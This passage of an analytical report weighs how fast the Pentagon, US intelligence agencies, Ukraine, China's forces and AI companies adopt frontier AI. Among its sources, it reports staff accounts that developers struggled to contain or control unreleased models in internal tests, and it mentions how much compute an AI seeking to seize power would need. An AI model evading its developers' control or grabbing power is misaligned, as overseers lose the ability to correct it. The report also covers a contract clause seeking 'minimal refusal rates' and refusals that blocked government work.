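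The department also probably couldn't pay that rate for everyone. At 100 times $235 per user, 1.7 million users would cost $40 billion a year, about 4% of its budget, which would draw objections. A thousand intelligence analysts at the same rate would cost $23.5 million, which might pass without much discussion. The department can therefore ignore cost for a small, important use and care about it for a large one, so an assessor should estimate its willingness to pay separately for each use.

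Buying from four suppliers at once doesn't settle whether the Pentagon ignores cost either, since buyers who care about price do it to make suppliers compete. The Pentagon had four contracts by the end of 2025, but they didn't put four models into use, and it still depended on Claude for its most sensitive work. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said it had been a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model", as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He seems to have meant classified work, because Gemini was already on GenAI.mil.

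### How long new models take to arrive

The table compares the dates on which products reached the public with the dates on which they reached the US military.

| Product | First public release | Earliest dated use in classified or specialist defence work | On GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | By September 2026, on Maven | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude | March 2023 | 2024 | Never |
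| Gemini | Late 2023 | No date given | December 2025 |
| Grok | Late 2023 | By September 2026, on Maven | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude Mythos | Announced 7 April 2026 for selected users | About mid-April 2026, at the National Security Agency | Never |

Maven is an intelligence and targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir. The table gives dates for whole product families, but Hegseth's 30-day target applies to each new model, so the table cannot show how often the department meets it. The table also overstates the delay, because GenAI.mil did not exist before December 2025.

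ChatGPT's path onto the platform gives a fairer measure. When GenAI.mil opened with Gemini, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By mid-June, the launch was planned for early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). ChatGPT went live on 31 August "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks after the planned date. The delay came after Hegseth had ordered deployment within 30 days.

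Specialist users got AI sooner. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, nine months before GenAI.mil opened, the department also had Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. The safety margin starts at first serious use, so these dates matter more to it than GenAI.mil's opening, which is closer to a measure of wide use.

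Mythos is the only product in the table that reached part of the military before the public could buy it. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, then offered it for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, deployed it within about two weeks. There is no sign that the government outbid anyone for it. Anthropic chose who could use the model, and it put resources into securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

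### Accreditation step by step

Accreditation is the security approval software needs before it may run on a government network. For a commercial AI model, the process is roughly as follows.

1. The government clears the company, if the work is classified. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.
2. Officials approve the cloud service that will host the model. They check it under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, and against the department's own Impact Levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data. Claude received approval for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok had cleared level 5 by the time they joined GenAI.mil.
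3. Testers examine the model itself. The cloud providers and the department give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its responses with those of other models and of people. They also test its security. The supplier answers questions but does not run or supervise the evaluation.
4. An official signs an authorization to operate, which accepts the remaining risk of running the system on a particular network. Other parts of the department can rely on that decision or repeat the work. Hegseth wants them to rely on it.

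A supplier normally goes through the company clearance and the initial hosting approval once. It has to repeat testing and sign-off for every model, because developers replace a model like Claude completely with a newly trained one rather than patching it as they would ordinary software.

Future delays will therefore probably be shorter than those of 2026. Google, OpenAI and xAI now have approved products on GenAI.mil, and their next models can skip much of the process, so thirty days may be realistic for them. A product from a start-up with no clearance could still take well over a year to reach a classified network, however much the department offered to pay.

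Money can shorten some of these delays, because the department can hire more testers and run tests in parallel. It can't so easily make officials willing to sign. Hegseth is trying to change that directly by telling staff to approach risk decisions "as if we were at war". If they obey, accreditation will get faster partly because they check less, and testers will have less time to find faults.

### Integration and staff

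A model that has passed every check can still be of limited use. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. This is one anonymous person's account, and it may not hold everywhere, since the platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July.

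The version of ChatGPT that arrived in August centres on chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with other features to follow. Its uses include planning documents and travel forms. Agents may reach the network much later than ChatGPT itself, so an assessor interested in long autonomous tasks should ask when agents arrived.

Plumb and Horowitz, both former senior defence officials, think the larger problem is that successful trials fail to spread. In August 2025, they complained that the Pentagon was "stuck in experimentation mode" with its new AI contracts. They blamed slow budgeting and a reorganisation that had just moved the CDAO down into the research department, and warned of a shrinking workforce. Plumb used to run the CDAO, so she had a stake in its standing. Hegseth's strategy has since given it more authority. Their best example of success is a programme that links information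 from all the services for commanders. They present it as fast, but it took two years, with 18 months to produce a minimum working version and another six to deploy it worldwide.

Hegseth's strategy orders special hiring and pay for technical staff, and gives each part of the department 60 days to produce a plan for recruiting and training them. Training takes longer than hiring. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn. But having more users will not by itself provide the expert reviewers that agents' longer tasks require.

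### Whether a supplier can slow the department

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether a supplier could restrain a military customer by attaching conditions. Anthropic's terms for defence users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce them technically.

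In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law.

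The department held that the military decides how to use what it buys, within the law. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception, which would be a serious handicap in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that commanders can't be sure they can rely on a critical system if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

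On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He also said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

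Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both men allowed a phase-out of up to six months so the department could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract language, "I think we are very close here."

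#### Two laws and two courts

The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the measures in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first set on 26 March. Tillman (2026) reports in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* that she wrote they appeared "designed to punish" the company. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company weighed less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic was then excluded from defence contracts but could still work for other agencies.

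Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the law on supply-chain risks. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company. Lin left the department free to buy from someone else.

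On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the supplier, was enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But ChatGPT and Grok are unpredictable too, which makes unpredictability a weak reason for singling out one supplier, so the argument has to depend mostly on distrust.

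On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of defence contracts.

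#### What the dispute cost each side

On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, though he had a strong interest in saying so. Replacing one model took more than six months, even with orders from the president and other suppliers ready to take over.

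But the department kept using Claude in the meantime, reportedly in the Iran war as well. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude off GenAI.mil and forced the department to spend time on a migration, but the company could not alter or shut down the copies already on military networks.

A supplier has more power over the next model. If it withholds that model, the customer is left with a system that falls further behind every month, and Hegseth complains in his strategy about models that are "months or years old". But this would slow the military much only if the other leading suppliers also refused, and they can see what refusal might cost. Anthropic told the court, without contradiction, that if the blocked measures returned it would lose half or more of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue. The department is also spreading its work across several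 models, so the next supplier to object will probably delay it less.

### The request for fewer refusals

Refusals can also slow a model's users. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with the commercial version of Claude because it refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military user has similar reasons to want a model that refuses less, since safeguards that block requests about weapons or pathogens will sometimes block legitimate defence work.

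Contract papers suggest that the Pentagon wanted AI that rarely refused requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained that version through a freedom of information lawsuit, in which it had asked for final contracts and no drafts. A separate document shows that both sides agreed to a contract version with the same number on 6 February 2026, three days before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil.

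OpenAI says the clause came from a draft it rejected, and that it has never agreed to such wording. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. No document in the release is labeled a draft. What OpenAI signed is unclear, but by its own account the department proposed the clause. Much of the document is blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials wanted to remove only mistaken refusals or safeguards as well.

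### Paying any price, wanting speed and getting it

The department's willingness to pay, its leaders' desire for speed, and the speed they achieve need separate estimates. An assessor can treat a small specialist unit as a buyer who ignores cost, but should assume that the department watches the price of anything it gives to millions of people. The leaders' desire for speed needs little further proof. How quickly the department adopts a new tool depends largely on whether the supplier already has approval and whether the tool fits the systems people work on.

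The table shows the head start a buyer would gain by ignoring price, minus approval time, if prices fall tenfold a year. The two approval times are Hegseth's 30-day target and the 203 days that ChatGPT took. The launch premium of 3 comes from Ord's most expensive measured case, and the premium of 200 comes from his hypothetical.

| Launch premium | Head start from price alone | After 30 days of approval | After 203 days of approval |
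|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 1 month behind | 7 months behind |
| 3 | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month behind |
| 200 | 28 months | 27 months | 21 months |

The top row applies to agents that cost less from the first day than the people they replace, and the military starts using these later than ordinary firms do. The reanalysis of METR's records suggests that current agents are in this group. After a slow approval, the military is still far ahead only if the capability is very expensive. Integration lowers these figures further, but only by the extra time the military needs compared with a firm, since firms also have to fit new tools into their work.

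The table assumes that the military and the public can buy a system starting on the same day. It does not apply when a developer gives the government a model that it withholds from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

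## Judging other early users: intelligence agencies, other armed forces and AI companies

The Pentagon gets most AI later than ordinary customers do, so another user may be the first to put it to serious use. Intelligence agencies want a few powerful tools more than they want millions of chatbot accounts. Foreign armed forces may have fewer rules to follow or be facing a war. AI companies have their own models before anyone else does. An assessor can ask the same three questions about each of these users as about the Pentagon: whether it pays far more than others, how much its leaders want speed, and how soon it actually puts new AI to work.

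### The NSA's early access to Mythos

Anthropic held Mythos back from the public in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave a preview version to around 40 organisations. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the NSA was one of them, and its British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

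The NSA tried Mythos on its own systems first, then on Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide the agency's use of it, TechSpot reported, citing the Financial Times. The work was still experimental in August. Officials told The New York Times that the NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

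The defensive tests already count as serious use, because the NSA relies on them to find security holes before an enemy does. Accounts differ on how well Mythos did. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). It is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in a real operation against a foreign network.

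The NSA got the preview before the general market, but dozens of other organisations got it at about the same time. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and others had introduced "a growing family of models with similar capabilities", as Defense One put it. The agency's lead over the general market was therefore about four months, or longer if developers restricted the newer models too.

What the NSA paid is not public, but other organisations' experience also suggests that permission mattered more than money. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps banks and power plants defend their networks, still lacked access in late April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The White House refused to let Anthropic admit about 70 more companies. Officials worried about security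 and believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. When capacity is short, each new customer can slow the service for existing ones, and offering more money does not increase the supply of chips that month.

The NSA's own access was fragile. In June 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, forcing it to withdraw its newest models, including Mythos 5. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find flaws, lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the government let Anthropic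 restore the model to selected organisations about a week later. Anthropic had not refused the NSA anything, and the agency could not have avoided the interruption by paying more.

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, is trying to avoid this kind of dependence. Its chief AI officer told Axios that it was building systems that could run any model its operators wanted, even an open-source Chinese one (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). That protects it against losing a supplier, but an open model gives it no lead over others, because anyone can download the model on the day it is released.

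### Models that refuse less

An agency can also be ahead because its version of a model has different safeguards. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Gov models were already in use "at the highest level of U.S. national security" when the company announced them in June 2025. Only people working in classified environments could use the models, whose intended uses included intelligence analysis, threat assessment, strategic planning and support for operations.

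Anthropic says its Claude Gov models refuse less when they handle classified information, and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Fewer refusals make the models more useful to analysts, but also give them more chances to answer wrongly. If Claude Gov misreads intelligence reports that the public version of Claude would have refused to handle, only people with security clearances will be able to notice.

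### Most intelligence staff are behind the public

Intelligence agency leaders want speed as much as Pentagon leaders do. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Congressman Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

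The same memorandum is good evidence that intelligence agencies were not generally ahead of the market. It gives agency heads 120 days to revise their purchasing to close "the capability gap" between what the public has and what national security staff have. The administration would not have ordered this if it thought its intelligence agencies were generally ahead. GovExec (2026) also describes a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly.

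The CIA fits this description. In May 2024, one of its officials said that it was trying out all the major generative models but that it was "still early days", according to Fortune (2024). By the end of 2025, it had run more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, Defense One (2026) reported. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft and check their work. The CIA planned to introduce them over "the coming years", according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), and Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. At the time, companies were already selling agents to the public.

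The NSA's hackers had Mythos in April, but in September the agency was still planning how to use AI for the much larger job of sorting intercepted communications. The head of its cybersecurity directorate said then that "right now we're looking at how to use an AI" for that work (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). As at the Pentagon, specialists got new AI well before most of the staff.

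### Seeing a model before its release

Since June 2026, the US government has also had a formal way to access models that nobody outside the developer has used. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, lets developers volunteer to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The access period is up to 30 days, after Trump rejected an earlier draft that set it at 90, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

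The 30 days come before the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that defend important networks. The public may wait much longer, so the government's possible lead over the public is 30 days plus the time between the release to partners and the release to the public. The order also allows for limits on how the government uses what it receives, so access for testing need not include permission to run operations.

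In late August, nobody had confirmed that any company was handing over models under this arrangement. In December, though, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government sees some models early, but this gives it a head start only if its hackers and analysts are allowed to use them before release.

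### China's armed forces and the supply of chips

A buyer who ignores price can still run out of chips. This matters for China's armed forces because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese general with an unlimited budget can outbid Chinese companies for chips already in the country, or the state can reassign them, but neither increases the number of chips in China.

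How much a shortage delays a use depends on its size. Suppose a job needs *N* chips today, the army can get *S* of them, and better algorithms cut the number needed by a factor of *e* each year. If *S* stays the same, the army waits

ln(*N*/*S*)/ln *e* years.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms. At that rate, an army with 10,000 chips must wait two years to do a job that now needs 90,000. The formula does not include the buyer's willingness to pay, *K*. A job that needs 500 chips can start at once, so chip controls delay AI much more for a whole army than for a small group of hackers. The 80,000 Hours interviewer made a similar point to Ord about an AI that tried to seize power. He suggested that if each copy needed enormous computing power, the world might not have enough to run all the copies the AI would need.

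To apply the price test, an assessor needs procurement notices that name both a product and a sum. A notice asking for software built on a commercial model shows interest. A contract award with a price lets the assessor compare what the army pays with what a Chinese company pays, and a delivery date shows how fast the army got the product. Secret purchases leave no notice. Units can also download open-weight models without buying them, though no earlier than the public can, and the spending would then show up under servers and installation.

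China's armed forces would need early access to a Chinese developer's unreleased model, or a stolen one, to get ahead of the public. According to VandeHei, some in US intelligence fear that China could steal AI companies' work on the mathematics of encryption and use it to make progress on breaking codes.

Most of the testimony about whether other armed forces want speed comes from their rivals. Sullivan lists China among the countries racing to build AI into their forces, and Trump, in his June memorandum, accuses America's competitors of deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Neither gives dates that would allow a comparison with commercial use.

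### Ukraine's short approvals

Ukraine has to watch costs because it is fighting a larger and richer country and depends on foreign aid, but it still tries out new weapons very quickly. Brave1, a government-backed body that supports defence technology, runs a programme called "Test in Ukraine" that lets foreign companies try their products in combat. The companies get performance data during the fighting, along with comments from soldiers and engineers. Sullivan reports that Brave1's head told them "there's no need to wait months for testing permits".

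Skipping permits can put a buyer as far ahead as a large budget can. If approvals take 12 months for firms elsewhere and one month for an army, the army is 11 months ahead at the ordinary price. With prices falling tenfold a year, a buyer would have to pay about eight times that price to get the same lead. An assessor who looks only for rich buyers would therefore miss Ukraine, which can move early by skipping permits.

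Sullivan attributes the speed to the absence of the usual safeguards, and points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are harmed when a product fails. The war must also explain some of the speed. Steckler expected a total war to lower most of the barriers that slow the US military, and Ukraine's experience fits that.

But Brave1's head was describing trials, and had an interest in promoting the programme. A drone can reach the front for testing within weeks and never be issued to more than one unit. Many of these products also have no civilian buyers, so there is no commercial adoption date to compare with Ukraine's. For software that civilians do use, such as a program that recognises objects in video, Ukraine's short approvals could give its forces a head start over commercial users, and reports of faults would at least reach the manufacturer.

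### AI companies' use of their own models

A developer can start using its model before anyone else. It needs no contract to do so, and no government accreditation for its own offices. It has already paid for training, so each further use costs only the chips and electricity, while customers' prices usually have to cover training, staff and profit as well. If running a model costs a third of what customers pay, prices fall tenfold a year, and price is the only obstacle, the developer gets a head start of almost six months.

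That advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because a chip used by the company's own researchers can't also serve paying customers. Using it internally then costs the company close to the market price in lost sales. The company may still think the internal work is worth more, especially if that work is building the next model.

Developers can use a great deal of computing to run their models before release. Ord gives the example of a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. This was a test, not serious use, but hardly any customer would have paid for it.

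*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) provides the best evidence that companies are now well ahead of their customers. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

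OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company was also responsible for how it used models itself. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that it had stronger models internally.

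Some of the internal use is serious research that mathematicians will build on. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Mills doesn't say how many months ahead the companies are. If, for example, a company uses each model for six months before releasing it, and the time horizon of the best agents doubles every 3.6 months, the company's agents can handle tasks about three times as long as its customers' agents can.

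### Whether the state deploys first

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Codebreaking should be the hardest field for a company to lead in, because the NSA has worked on it for decades. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

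This does not prove that the companies know more than the NSA, whose best tools are secret. The agency may have already known the mathematics and been alarmed that others were finding it. But the companies found it without buying anything from the state or waiting for its approval, and the officials who wanted them to stop had to ask them to.

An agency that depends on a commercial model normally can't use it before the developer does. Suppose a developer starts relying on a new model in January, then gives access to the government on 1 April, trusted partners on 1 May and the public on 1 July. An agency that needs 30 days to approve the model starts using it on 1 May, two months before the public and four months after the developer. If approval takes 203 days, as it did for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the agency starts in late October, nearly four months after the public.

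Government checks on new models can widen the developer's lead. Blocking a release makes the public wait longer, but the developer can keep using the model unless officials stop that too. Some people who spoke to Mills want companies to keep their strongest models in-house permanently and give outsiders only products built on them. The models themselves might then never be widely used, while a single company ran thousands of copies on its own work.

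The state can still be the first to use AI for things that only states do. Anthropic has no reason to break into North Korea's military networks, so if Mythos is ever used for that, an agency will probably be the first to do it. A government that trained its own frontier model would also not have to wait for a supplier. But the state is probably not the first to use AI for research, programming and mathematics, which developers have strong reasons to automate. For those capabilities, an assessor should count the safety margin from the day the developer's own staff began to rely on them, which may be months before any contract or announcement.

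| User | Does it pay far more than others? | Wish for speed | Speed achieved | Likely start, compared with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Unknown, and permission mattered more for Mythos | Strong, backed by a presidential order | Weeks for some NSA hackers, years for most CIA analysts | Months earlier for a few uses, later for most |
| China's armed forces | Only priced contract awards could show it | Strong, by American accounts | Chip shortages delay large uses much more than small ones | No earlier with downloaded models, possibly earlier with unreleased or stolen ones |
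| Ukraine's armed forces | Unlikely, on a budget that depends on aid | Very strong, because of the war | Combat trials without months of permits | Earlier where civilian approvals are slow |
| AI companies | No, they pay running costs and give up some sales | Strong, though Anthropic and OpenAI say they may slow down | Immediate, once a model works | Earliest, by an unpublished number of months |

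## Checking the estimate against earlier military purchases

The estimates so far rest on a few years of AI prices and announcements. Older technologies have a longer record, so historians already know how long the government's head start lasted and what happened to the faults. Some part of the US government used integrated circuits, the Predator drone, the hacking tool EternalBlue and naval nuclear reactors before civilians could or would. An Army reactor that exploded in 1961 is a useful contrast to the Navy's.

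### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components in one piece of silicon. The armed forces wanted chips because their equipment kept breaking down. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the industry published by RAND, cites a 1952 study that found faulty vacuum tubes kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly. Transistors failed less often than tubes, but designers kept using more parts. A B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active components as a wartime B-17, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command booklet from about 1965.

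Early chips cost many times as much as the handful of components each one replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. That year, the MIT engineers designing the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer ordered samples from two makers. Fairchild charged $29.10 each and shipped within days, while Texas Instruments charged $1,000 each for 64 hand-built chips and took much longer, according to EEJournal. Apollo still bought 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each because its computer had to be small and light. By 1965, the Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile was the larger customer, and its contractor spent $16 million on chips that year, according to Electronics World (1965). IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against chips for its new 360 series of computers.

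Slomovic puts the government's share of US chip sales at 100% in 1962, 85% in 1964, 53% in 1966 and 37% in 1968. Government spending rose throughout, from $4 million to $115 million a year, but civilian spending rose faster. Electronics World puts the military share at only about 65% for 1964. The two may differ because Slomovic's early figures are estimates and include NASA.

The first commercial product with a chip was a Zenith hearing aid, which had appeared by 1964. Its circuit was related to one developed for a NASA satellite. Civilians therefore began using chips about two years after the government did, and they became the larger group of buyers in 1967, five years after the government started.

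These dates allow a rough test of the head-start formula. Electronics World projected that the average price of a chip would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970, a factor of about 1.5 a year. In the mid and late 1950s, the armed forces paid about twice as much for each semiconductor device as private customers did. Assuming they would also pay double for chips, the formula gives a head start of 1.6 years, close to the two years before the hearing aid appeared.

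The match may be partly luck. Part of that double price went toward tougher devices, and prices sometimes fell much faster than the projection. According to the Air Force booklet, makers shipped four times as many chips in 1964 while their quarterly revenue stayed fairly steady, which implies that prices fell to roughly a quarter of their earlier level. At that rate, a buyer paying double would be only six months ahead.

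At the slower rate of price decline, a buyer would have to pay about 8.5 times the ordinary price to get a five-year lead. With AI prices falling five- to tenfold a year, the same premium would give a lead of only 11 to 16 months. An assessor who uses a lead from the 1960s should therefore adjust it for how fast prices fall now.

### How Apollo's engineers tested chips

MIT's engineers used one simple type of chip for all the computer's logic. They had to buy it in very large numbers, which gave its faults many chances to show themselves. Hanley, Partridge and Hall (1965) describe the testing in *The Application of Failure Analysis in Procuring and Screening of Integrated Circuits*. Each lot of up to 5,000 chips went through roughly these steps:

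1. Testers moved the chips back and forth between an oven at 150°C and a chamber at −65°C, then baked them for a week.
2. They spun the chips in a centrifuge at 20,000 times the force of gravity, and ran them for another week.
3. Engineers analysed the chips that failed and sorted the failures by how reliably the tests would catch others of the same kind.
4. If too many failures were of a kind the tests could miss, the engineers could reject the whole lot, including the chips that had passed.
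5. They told the manufacturer what had gone wrong.

Rejecting whole lots dealt with faults such as slow corrosion, which might take months to break a chip. Two weeks of testing would catch only a few of the affected chips, but those few suggested that others in the same lot might fail later.

*A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) compares three chip makers. In the initial qualification tests, 5% of one maker's chips failed, against 26% and 58% of the others'. On Hall's cautious estimates, the best maker's chips then failed in use at a rate of 0.005% per thousand hours and the worst maker's at 1.8%, 360 times as high. After more running time, Hall lowered the estimate for the best maker to 0.0015% but had no reason to lower the other two.

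So the tests mainly showed MIT whose chips to buy, and did not make every manufacturer's chips better. The clearest improvement came after one production line stopped between June and October 1964. Several lots made after the restart were worse than before, customers quickly reported the faults, and the failure rate came down again. MIT had accepted some of the bad lots on waivers because it was unsure where to set its limits, and several of those lots later produced failures that the tests had not caught.

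Rejecting lots this way added about as much to a manufacturer's costs as a standard sample test, so a buyer who watched costs could have done the same, given enough chips to learn from. Hanley and colleagues also presented the method and its full specifications at a conference in Chicago in November 1965, so other buyers could copy it. Slomovic found that some military chips went straight into civilian products. More often, makers used what they had learned from military production to design new chips for commercial customers.

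### The Predator drone

The Predator is an unmanned aircraft that can fly for 24 hours and send back live video. It first flew in 1994 and had completed four combat deployments by 2001, according to FlightGlobal (2001). It was used in the Kosovo war in 1999, before its main operational test, a trial under realistic conditions, in October 2000. The Mitchell Institute (2022) credits the speed to Big Safari, an Air Force office for rapid purchases, and to commanders who knew what they needed.

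The Air Force got the Predator early by accepting an unfinished aircraft, not by paying more. Each one cost less than $3.5 million, which made it "attritable", or cheap enough to lose, according to *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, part of the annual report for 1998 from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E).

In 2001, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, concluded from its test that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001) reports that rain interfered with the drone's communications and made it worse at locating targets, and that it could not do its job at night. The Predator also flew low and slowly enough to be easy to shoot down. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* applies DOT&E's conclusion to the armed version, but the test covered the surveillance version and took place before the Predator first launched missiles in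 2001.

*The Little Predator That Could*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged losing about 20 Predators since the programme began, and that an Air Force official said most went down over enemy territory. CounterPunch counted only five probable shootdowns. Both could be right, since an aircraft can also break down over enemy territory. Calculating a loss rate would also require the hours flown. At $3.5 million each, 20 aircraft would have cost at most $70 million. CounterPunch put the losses in the hundreds of millions by assuming $25 million for each Predator, a price that may include ground equipment.

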